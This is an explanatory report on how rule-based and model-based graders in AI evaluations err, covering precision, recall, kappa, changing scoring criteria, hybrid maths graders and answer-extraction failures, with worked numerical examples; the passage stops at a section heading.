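# Reliability of model-based graders in AI evaluations when scoring criteria change

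## How automated graders work and how their errors are counted

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks to measure what the model can do or how it behaves. People can score the responses, but large evaluations produce more than people can read, so evaluators often use an automated grader. Some graders are programs that compare an answer with a key by fixed rules. Others are language models, called judges or autograders, that receive the response and a description of what counts as a good one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of public bodies that work on AI measurement, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems.

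Graders make mistakes, and the final score does not distinguish these from mistakes by the model being evaluated. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 152 questions from three physics benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model, had been marked wrong on every attempt. The physicists found the model at fault in four cases. In the other 148, the grader had rejected a right answer, or the question or its reference solution was faulty.

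The mistakes also change when evaluators revise the criterion, which is what a response must do or contain to receive a given verdict. Evaluators revise it by correcting answer keys, editing scoring instructions or redefining the behaviour they are looking for. The same grader can be accurate under the old criterion and inaccurate under the new one.

### From a response to a score

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that require models to apply written rules to cases. They found that the published grader for LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, wrongly rejected a model's response to a tax question. The answer key gives $259,487, and the response began with $259,487.13, well within the allowed difference of about 10%.

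NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building rule-based graders, divides grading into four steps: extract the answer from the response, normalise it (put answer and key into comparable form), compare the two by some rule, and turn the result into a number. LegalBench's grader introduced an error before the first step by deleting every decimal point, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. The comparison then ran as written. It computes |p/(r + 0.1) − 1|, where p is the extracted amount and r is the key, and accepts anything below 0.1. Here the result is about 99, so the grader rejected the answer.

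The formula itself fails when the correct answer is zero. It accepts only amounts between 0.09 and 0.11, so it rejects zero and accepts ten cents.

Even a grading program without bugs depends on a choice about what to accept. *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes one grader that looks for the key anywhere in the response and another that by default looks for it at the end. If the key is "Paris", the response "Paris, not Lyon" passes the first check and fails the second, while "It is not Paris" passes both. Mathematical answers are harder to grade because the same quantity can be written in many ways. In the physics audit, a grader that measures how far apart two expressions are gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key was (√6/18)P, although the two are equal.

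A judge is a language model that grades the response in place of a comparison rule. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the default judge in Inspect receives the question, the response, the criterion and grading instructions. The criterion can differ from question to question ("The answer should name Paris as the capital of France") or stay fixed for a whole evaluation. For example, a test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, has no answer key, so the judge has to decide whether the response reinforces the belief. The instructions are to reason first and finish with a grade of C for correct or I for incorrect. An ordinary program then searches the judge's output for the last such grade. Judges often generate text with some randomness, so a borderline response can get different grades on different runs.

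The last step is to average the verdicts, and the result depends on which responses are included. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four responses: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code crashed, and one for which the judge produced no readable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it excludes the last two from the denominator. But if the target model writes an answer that a rule-based grader cannot read, Inspect counts that answer as wrong.

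How a grader counts missing answers can change a score substantially. The official grader for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, skipped any question for which a model had submitted no usable answer. When Xiao and Cai counted those questions as zero, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%, even though the grades of its submitted answers did not change. Haiku 5.5, which had no missing answers, stayed at 58.6%.

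### Changing the criterion and changing the grader

Criteria change in four main ways. The simplest is a new answer key. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations, the program that generated the key had ignored an instruction on the tax form to enter zero when a certain line comes out negative. Xiao and Cai restored that step, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, and regraded the responses they already had. The number accepted rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Some corrections are much larger. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research group Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

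A rubric is a set of written criteria, often with points attached. Its meaning can also change, so that different responses earn the points. One office task in the benchmark TheAgentCompany requires an AI agent to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The official grader checks only the cost. Xiao and Cai wrote test replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decision, and the grader gave them full credit. If the benchmark's maintainers added the budget decision to the scoring, those replies would correctly lose marks.

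Rewording a criterion changes its text but not which responses meet it. For example, "names Paris as the capital" might become "identifies the capital as Paris". The correct verdict on each response stays the same, so if a judge's verdict changes after the rewording, one of its two verdicts was wrong.

Finally, evaluators can change the definition or threshold of the behaviour they are counting. The threshold may be a number, as in a scheduling task in the benchmark WorkArena++ that allows at most one hour between requests. Its grader applied a limit of 24 hours, so a schedule with a two-hour gap passed when it should have failed. A behaviour such as sycophancy is defined in words. An evaluator might at first count only responses that endorse a false belief, and later also count responses that do not address it.

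In all of these cases the grader can stay the same. Evaluators also sometimes repair or replace a grader without changing the criterion. After Xiao and Cai fixed LegalBench's tax grader, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models they tested, with the same responses and answer key. Most of the gain came from keeping the decimal point, and the repair for zero-valued keys added four answers per model.

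To check a grader, evaluators need a sample of responses with trusted verdicts, usually from people. These verdicts remain valid if only the grader changes, so evaluators can test the old and new graders against them. If the criterion changes in substance, some of the verdicts are out of date, and someone has to label those responses again. If both change together, evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone which change moved them. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to keep criteria, rubrics and graders the same across any comparison. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a safeguard for judges that a provider may update without notice. The judge regrades an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of responses with human labels, at intervals. Because the collection stays the same, a lasting shift in its scores suggests that the judge has changed.

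Xiao and Cai allow evaluators to reuse old responses after correcting the answer key or repairing the grader, provided that the question and the material given to the target model are unchanged. If the revision restores a missing rule to the prompt, the target model has to answer again.

### Measuring how often a grader is wrong

A false positive occurs when the grader finds that a response meets the criterion and it does not. A false negative is the opposite: the response meets the criterion and the grader rejects it. "Positive" carries no praise here, since the criterion may be "gives a correct answer" or "helps with a crime". Three measures follow from these counts:

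- Precision is the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of responses meeting the criterion that the grader recognises.
- Specificity is the share of responses not meeting the criterion that the grader rejects.

A grader can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge assessed attempts to reconcile conflicting edits to software. Against human labels on 292 cases, it had a precision of 100% and a recall of 64.6%. It accepted no bad resolutions in that sample but rejected more than a third of the good ones, so the paper treats success rates based on this judge's verdicts as lower bounds. A second judge in the same paper had a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 93.8% on 20 cases. Only four of those 20 were bad, and it accepted two of them.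 That is a specificity of 0.5, which the precision and recall don't show, though four cases are too few to estimate it with any confidence.

Many validation studies report a simpler figure, the percentage of responses on which the judge and a person agree. This can be misleading when most responses get the same verdict. Suppose two graders each read 100 responses. Both accept 88, both reject 2, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. Each grader therefore accepts 93 responses, and the two agree on 90%. Two graders who each accepted 93% of responses at random would still agree on about 87%.

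Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement. In the notation of *Beyond kappa*, a paper on diagnostic ratings, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

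Similar agreement rates can have very different kappas. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports 89.5% agreement between its judge and one human reviewer, with a kappa of 0.69. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, found that 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Some researchers distrust kappa because of this sensitivity. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the paradox that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one outcome dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, including PABAK. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so the two graders above would score 0.80.

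Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) can hide a useless grader, even though it looks fairer to graders. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the human labels agreed on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The judge had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Its PABAK would be 0.94, but its kappa is zero. For anyone using that judge to find inaccuracies, kappa is more informative than PABAK, and the count of inaccuracies found, none out of three, is more informative still.

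### When the criterion widens and the grader stays the same

Suppose an evaluation collects 1,000 responses, of which 200 meet the criterion. The grader flags 180 of these and 40 of the other 800, or 220 in all. The evaluators then adopt a broader criterion that also counts 100 borderline responses the old one excluded. The grader's verdicts stay the same, with 5 of those 100 flagged.

| | Old criterion | Broader criterion |
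|---|---|---|
| Responses that meet it | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged among these | 180 | 185 |
| Responses that do not meet it | 800 | 700 |
| Flagged among these | 40 | 35 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Recall falls from 0.90 to 0.62, while specificity stays the same and precision rises slightly. An evaluator who checked only the flagged responses would not detect the problem. The headline result is also unchanged, since the grader still flags 22% of responses. That figure was slightly above the true rate of 20% under the old criterion but is well below the true rate of 30% under the new one.

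The link between the true rate and the reported one is a short formula. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers in AI training, use a version of it for individual verdicts. Averaged over many responses, it becomes:

reported rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true rate

where f is the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) and m is the false-negative rate (one minus recall). Under the old criterion this gives 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.22. Evaluators can run the formula backwards to correct a score for grader error, but only with error rates that belong to the current criterion. With the old rates, the correction would turn 22% into 20%, when the answer is now 30%.

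The new errors are also concentrated in borderline responses, which account for 95 of the 115 qualifying responses the grader now misses. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard agreement measures cannot separate random noise from such consistent bias, and proposes statistical models that can. If one target model produces more borderline responses than another, the grader will inflate or deflate its score by more, which will also distort the comparison between the two.

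The example assumes that the grader flags borderline responses at its old false-positive rate, 5%. That is probably too low for many real graders, because borderline responses resemble qualifying ones. But the assumption has a limited effect on recall, because the grader flagged only 40 responses outside the old criterion. If all 40 were borderline, recall would fall to 220 out of 300, or 0.73, under the new criterion, and specificity would rise to 1. If none were, recall would fall to 0.60.

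Evaluators have to measure how a real grader behaves at the boundary between categories, where the trusted labels are least reliable. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the judge and the human author could both easily tell an answered question from an unanswered one, but both had difficulty telling a plain answer from a slightly overstated one. The author reviewed twelve disagreements and found that five were the author's own errors, three were clear misses by the judge and four were borderline.

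Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical swab test for patients who seek care for symptoms. Its sensitivity is 80% when measured against a standard molecular test, but 68% when measured against laboratory culture, which also detects cases with fewer bacteria.

In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) show the effect in real data. They evaluated coronavirus antibody tests on 856 blood samples, then recalculated the results without the 241 samples that had intermediate values. The measured sensitivity of the four main tests rose by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points. Validating a judge only on clear-cut responses inflates its measured performance in the same way, and that performance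 will drop when a broader definition brings in borderline responses.

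## Checking maths answers with rules and with models

Most maths questions have one right answer, so the criterion is simply that the final answer must equal the key. As in the physics audit, the hard part is recognising when two different expressions are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared programs and language models at this task in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They found that a grader's error rates depend on the questions and on the target model, even when the criterion and the grader stay the same.

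### What rule-based graders miss

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths collections that developers use to train models: Math, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. Models of different strengths answered them, producing 8,000 responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response as right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. To check these labels, two people independently graded 1,000 examples, 200 of which came from a fifth collection of general science questions. Agreement between their verdicts and GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93.

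The paper then tested three widely used rule-based graders on the responses of one target model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model of the time with 32 billion parameters. On the maths collections all three had a precision of about 99% or more, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. Their recall was lower:

| Rule-based grader | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
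|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| HuggingFace | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's headline recall of 86% is Verl's average over the four maths collections. The other two graders average about 92% and 93%. Verl's program mostly compares strings of characters, while the others can parse LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas, and recognise more equivalent expressions. Much of the gap between 86% and full recall therefore comes from the choice of program.

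Even the better programs reject answers that a maths teacher would accept. In one of the paper's examples, the key is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the response is the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the key is π/4 and the response is 45°. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the HuggingFace grader rejected more than half of the right answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed slightly less well with people's on Skywork-OR1 and on science (a kappa of 0.91 on each), but that difference is far too small to explain the drop in recall.

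### Why recall falls as target models improve

Huang and colleagues also found that the HuggingFace grader's recall averaged 0.92 on the two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models. They attribute the difference to complex problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the grader marks incorrectly.

A program's recall can fall on a better model because recall is measured only on right answers, and a better model gets different questions right. Suppose a program recognises 98% of right answers that are simple numbers and 70% of those that are long expressions. If simple numbers make up 95% of a weak model's right answers and 80% of a strong model's, the program's recall is about 97% on the weak model and 92% on the strong one.

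The grader then understates progress. If the weak model is right on 60% of questions and the strong one on 80%, the grader will score them at about 58% and 74%. The measured gap is 16 points instead of 20, even though the grader never accepted a wrong answer.

Rejections are also less trustworthy when the target model is good. Consider a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and all wrong ones. About 9% of its rejections are mistakes if the target model is right half of the time, and about 47% are if the model is right 90% of the time. So a high share of mistaken rejections doesn't by itself show that the grader has a high false-negative rate. *TinyV*, a study of a large training collection, reports that over 38% of responses were false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe the figure as 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that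 the grader rejected, could be much smaller.

### Giving the rejected answers to a model

The programs are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid grader in which a program grades every response and a language model rechecks only those the program rejected. If the model finds the answer equivalent to the key, the response passes.

To choose a model for this job, they tested candidates only on responses that the HuggingFace grader had not accepted. These are hard cases, so the models did much worse on them than on the full set of responses. The table shows both sets of results, averaged over the four maths collections. The responses again come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

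| Grader | Precision on rejected responses | Recall on rejected responses | Precision on all responses | Recall on all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 | 0.44 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
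| HuggingFace rules | – | – | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The DeepSeek 7B model's recall of 0.59 on rejected responses means that it misses 41% of the right answers that the program had already missed, not 41% of all right answers. Its precision is low partly because few of the rejected responses were right. Random guessing has a precision close to the share of right answers in the sample, which puts that share at only about one in six, so a judge had many chances to accept a wrong answer.

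The hybrid's recall follows from the two stages. If the program recognises a share r of all right answers, and the model recognises a share m of those the program missed, then:

hybrid recall = r + (1 − r) × m

On the Math collection, r is 0.951 and m for the DeepSeek 7B model is 0.53, which gives 0.977. Huang and colleagues measured the same figure.

The main training experiment used the smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the second stage. This raised average recall from 93% to 96%, with an average precision of 98%. Precision fell most on the hardest collection, Skywork-OR1, from 99% to 95%. This kind of hybrid can only add acceptances, so it recovers false negatives at the risk of new false positives.

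On its own, the 1.5B model would have been a poor grader, because it rejected almost a quarter of correct answers, more than any of the three programs did on average in maths. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models overthinking easy cases. These errors do little harm in the hybrid, because the program has already accepted most of the easy answers.

They then used the graders in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on its own answers with the grader's verdicts as rewards. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepscaleR, rose from an average of 41.0% on six maths benchmarks to 57.3% with the hybrid and 55.0% with the rules alone. The hybrid's lead ranged from 0.3 points on OlympiadBench to 5.1 on AIME 2024, and it took 25.7% more training time. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences between graders deserve caution. The advantage was larger on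 science, where a hybrid with general-verifier reached 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 41.4% for the rules. However, a grader that was accurate on a fixed set of responses did not always stay reliable once a model trained against it.

Researchers still use the hybrid design with newer judges. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Luna to grade maths answers only when the answer key is a description that no program can check. For search questions, the model checks answers that fail an exact match.

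The second stage can account for most of a score. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn olympiad skills from textbooks, graded 6,720 answers from the model Qwen3-8B. Its rules accepted 739, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accepted 1,753 of the rest, raising the share accepted from 11% to 37%. The paper reports that the rules have a recall of about 30%, but this assumes that every answer the judge accepted was right.

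*StudyBench* also assumes that the judge would accept every answer the rules accept. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a similar assumption with another rule-based maths grader. Among 997 responses, GPT-5.5 rejected only one that the rules had accepted. When GPT-5.5 accepted an answer that the rules had not accepted, it was usually a correct answer that the rule-based grader had been unable to read.

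### Whether a grader rejects or accepts too much

These results suggest that rules reject too many right answers and that models, if anything, accept too many wrong ones. Figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, support this. They come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied both types of grader. According to Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

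These errors would distort a comparison in different ways. Suppose one target model answers 50% of the questions correctly and another 80%. The rule-based checker would score them at 44.8% and 71.7%, and the language model at 58.7% and 73.8%. The language model is slightly closer to the truth on the stronger target, but it shrinks the gap between the two targets from 30 points to 15, whereas the rule-based checker shrinks it to 27.

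As with the judge of merge conflicts, high precision can hide a high false-positive rate. In this example, the language model's precision would be 91% on the stronger target's responses and 71% on the weaker one's, with the same error rates on both. The stronger target gives fewer wrong answers, so the grader has fewer to accept by mistake. The high precision of the small judges in Huang and colleagues' test therefore does not rule out a substantial false-positive rate.

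Gupta and Joshi nevertheless argue that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what the grader checks and who built it, not on what type of grader it is. Part of their evidence comes from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which measured three reward models. A reward model is a language model trained to score responses, and these three did so without seeing an answer key.

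| Grader | Questions | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (school maths) | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K (school maths) | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
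| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

Like a rule-based grader, AceMath-7B-RM errs by rejecting correct solutions, but it does so more often. It rejects nearly two in five of them and almost never accepts a wrong one.

Two features of the experiment weaken its results as evidence about grading in general. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong maths solutions by changing numbers in correct ones. A solution altered like this may contradict itself, which would make it easier to catch than a model's own mistake. Reward models also produce a continuous score, which the researchers turned into a verdict with a cutoff. A lower cutoff would have accepted more right solutions and more wrong ones, so the balance of errors depends partly on the cutoff the evaluator chooses.

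Judges without an answer key can also be biased towards rejecting answers. In *RIDE* (2025), GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged answers to 2,000 maths questions without seeing the key. Their precision was around 90%, but their recall was relatively low. *RIDE* suggests that the judges rejected some responses for small errors in the working even though the final answer was right. Those rejections are false negatives if the criterion is a correct final answer, but many of them would be correct if the whole solution has to be right.

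A judge that is more lenient than the criterion can make the opposite error. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, accepts an answer that contains only part of the required set, which is a false positive if the question asks for all solutions. In both papers, the direction of the error depends on whether the judge applies a stricter or looser standard than the evaluators intended.

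There is less evidence on whether a grader's errors depend on who built it, but one comparison holds the task constant. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested several graders on the same 168 human-labelled answers. Two of them, small language models that different teams had trained specifically to check answers against a key, tended to err in opposite directions. CompassVerifier-3B had a precision of 91% and a recall of 65%, so it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. General-verifier had a precision of 83% and a recall of 93%, so it was more likely to err by accepting wrong ones.

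Rule-based graders can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an audit that compares graders by answer format, found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or larger. Aggarwal and colleagues found many more such errors in their test, whose questions have complicated answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They took 100 answers that only HuggingFace's program accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers removed those on which the two disagreed, leaving 168. The program was right on 10 of these and o3 on 158. Of the 93 remaining answers that the program had accepted, 88 were wrong.

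These counts show that the program's near-perfect precision on the four maths collections does not hold for every kind of answer. They are not an estimate of how often it accepts a wrong answer in ordinary use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement.

Gupta and Joshi are right that the type of grader does not determine whether it errs mostly by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. The type is still a useful guide for the common task of comparing a short final answer with a reliable key, where programs' errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. It is not a safe guide when the answers are more complicated, when the judge has no key, or when the grader checks something other than the answer, as the tests that grade computer code do.

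### Larger and newer judges

The general-purpose judges in Huang and colleagues' main comparison had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models in 2026. Larger judges do well when they have an answer key, but the gain from size can be small. On the 168 disputed answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, o3 94%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller general-purpose model, 92%.

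The choice of grader had a much larger effect in training, especially when the answers were complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues trained one small model on DeepscaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers and simple expressions. Its average score across their benchmarks was 28.7% with HuggingFace's program as the grader and 30.5% with a large model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they trained it on problems with complicated answers instead, it averaged 16.3% with HuggingFace's program and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B.

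A large judge can also replace the program entirely. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 to grade short answers to problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-5 checked only whether the final answer equalled the key, for example whether 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, and was not told which model had written the response. The researchers therefore expect any bias between models to be small.

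The test on disputed answers provides little evidence of how often a large judge is wrong overall, because its human labels cover only answers on which o3 and a program disagreed. If both accept the same wrong answer, the test will not detect it. Estimating a frontier judge's false-positive and false-negative rates would require trusted labels on an ordinary sample of responses, including those on which the graders agree.

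Written proofs are harder to grade because the judge has to assess the argument as well as the result. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared two frontier models with four smaller open models on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Every model's accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. A set of prompts aimed at the smaller models' particular mistakes raised their accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%, and Qwen3.5-35B then performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from Google.

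## How answer format makes graders disagree

To measure how often a grader rejects correct answers, researchers usually need people or a trusted model to say which answers are correct. Esther Xin's audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this step by working from the answer key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36. The grader receives the original as the key and the rewritten version as the response, so every rejection is a false negative.

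Xin tested four rule-based configurations, which returned 307,420 verdicts in total. Two use Math-Verify, HuggingFace's grading library, one with its default LaTeX setting and the other with a setting for plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which standardises the formatting of both strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

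| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Accepted, without synthetic keys | Answers with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 0% |

Each rate covers only the answer forms that the configuration is supposed to handle, so the inputs differ somewhat from row to row. Xin also generated 2,000 of the reference answers synthetically, because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets. Without these synthetic answers, the range shrinks from 41 points to 31 and the top two graders swap places.

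The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is expected, because more than a quarter of the pairs use forms, such as sets and unreduced fractions, that the plain-expression setting is not designed to handle. It rejected most of those pairs. The settings disagreed on about 36% of the other pairs, calculated from the paper's counts. Two research teams that both report using Math-Verify could therefore score the same responses quite differently.

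Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% under its plain-expression setting. The default setting accepted the LaTeX code for one half, for example, but rejected the same code followed by a full stop or a line break. These shares partly reflect the design of the test, since half of the answers given to the default setting were whitespace and punctuation variants. It rejected 37% of such variants, and about 37% of the much smaller number of rewritten sets. Stray punctuation is far easier to fix than rewritten sets, though, and the string normaliser rejected only 4.4% of the same whitespace and punctuation variants.

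Xin did not measure how often models write answers in each of these forms, so the acceptance rates are not estimates of the share of correct answers that would be recognised in ordinary use. HuggingFace's program recognised about 93% of correct answers on the real maths responses in Huang and colleagues' test.

### Crashes and tolerances

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it judged. It failed only by crashing or otherwise returning no verdict, which happened on every unreduced fraction and every set. Its recall is 87.3% if the evaluator counts missing verdicts as rejections and 100% if the evaluator drops them. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and its failures were wrong rejections.

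Crashes can also make a grader look strict. If it crashes on every wrong answer of a certain type, counting those crashes as rejections gives it a false-positive rate of zero for that type. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that received a verdict, separately.

Unreadable responses cause the same problem in published benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one task, the official program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the program left the others out of the denominator, so Gemma 4 scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither score is a good measure of the model's ability. Gemma 4 scored 70.9% after the researchers standardised the prompts, generation settings and grading.

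The cascade's perfect record on equivalent answers also hides its most serious flaw, which appears only on wrong ones. Its numerical comparison accepts an answer p for a key r if the relative difference is small enough:

|p − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001

The cascade allows a relative error of up to 0.0001, so the permitted absolute error grows with the key. It accepts 10,001 for a key of 10,000 but rejects 10,000 for a key of 9,999, and for a key of one million it would accept an answer that is off by 100. In Xin's test, it rejected all off-by-one answers to keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to keys of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16% on off-by-one answers averages these two groups, whose rates were 0% and 100%.

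A relative tolerance makes sense for a measured or rounded quantity, where small differences do not matter, but it is wrong for a count or an exact integer. The cascade cannot distinguish these cases, so the benchmark writer would have to specify the tolerance for each question.

### Finding the answer in the response

A grader has to find the final answer in a response before it can compare it with the correct one. Verma (2026) isolated this step in *Inference for Reasoning Models* by applying three extraction rules to the same saved responses from Qwen3-8B, which had answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once. GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, so comparing them is easy.

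| Extraction rule | Answers marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule often extracted an intermediate calculation instead of the final answer. The marker rule missed some responses that continued past the marker or gave their final value later. Verma did not check the extracted answers by hand, so the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate. A last-number rule would fail on any response that gives the answer and then mentions another number.

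Even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, a model's score can depend heavily on how that letter is read. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and read its answers in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, but the fourth gave 21.1%. The fourth method used the answer letter with the highest probability at the very start of the reply, but the chat format did not reliably put the letter there. The gap between this method and reading the letter from a written reply was 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Comparing the three models with the faulty method would therefore mostly reflect how each one starts a reply.

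Berriche and colleagues found a similar case in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that reports several metrics for the same responses. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in security, scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the key and 80.0% when only its beginning had to match. In another benchmark, a limit of five output tokens was below the provider's minimum, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the extractor picked up a few letters from the error messages that matched the key. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

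Whether a rejection over format is an error depends on the criterion. Some evaluations test whether a model follows formatting instructions, and in those a correct answer in the wrong place should fail. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight benchmarks and found that none aimed to measure format compliance. The extraction rules had in effect added a requirement the designers did not intend.

Extraction errors can also produce a false experimental effect. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied whether a model repeats an earlier wrong answer after it receives evidence for the right one. In a preliminary test with a small model, 154 of 400 responses were scored as correct when the conversation contained no wrong answer, and none of 400 when it did, an apparent 38.5-point loss of accuracy.

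When the researchers read the responses, they found the right answer in every one. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source, and the extraction program kept the citation marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often when the conversation contained a wrong answer. When the program was changed only to delete the marker, it scored all 800 responses as correct and the effect disappeared.

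### Which kinds of answer cause trouble

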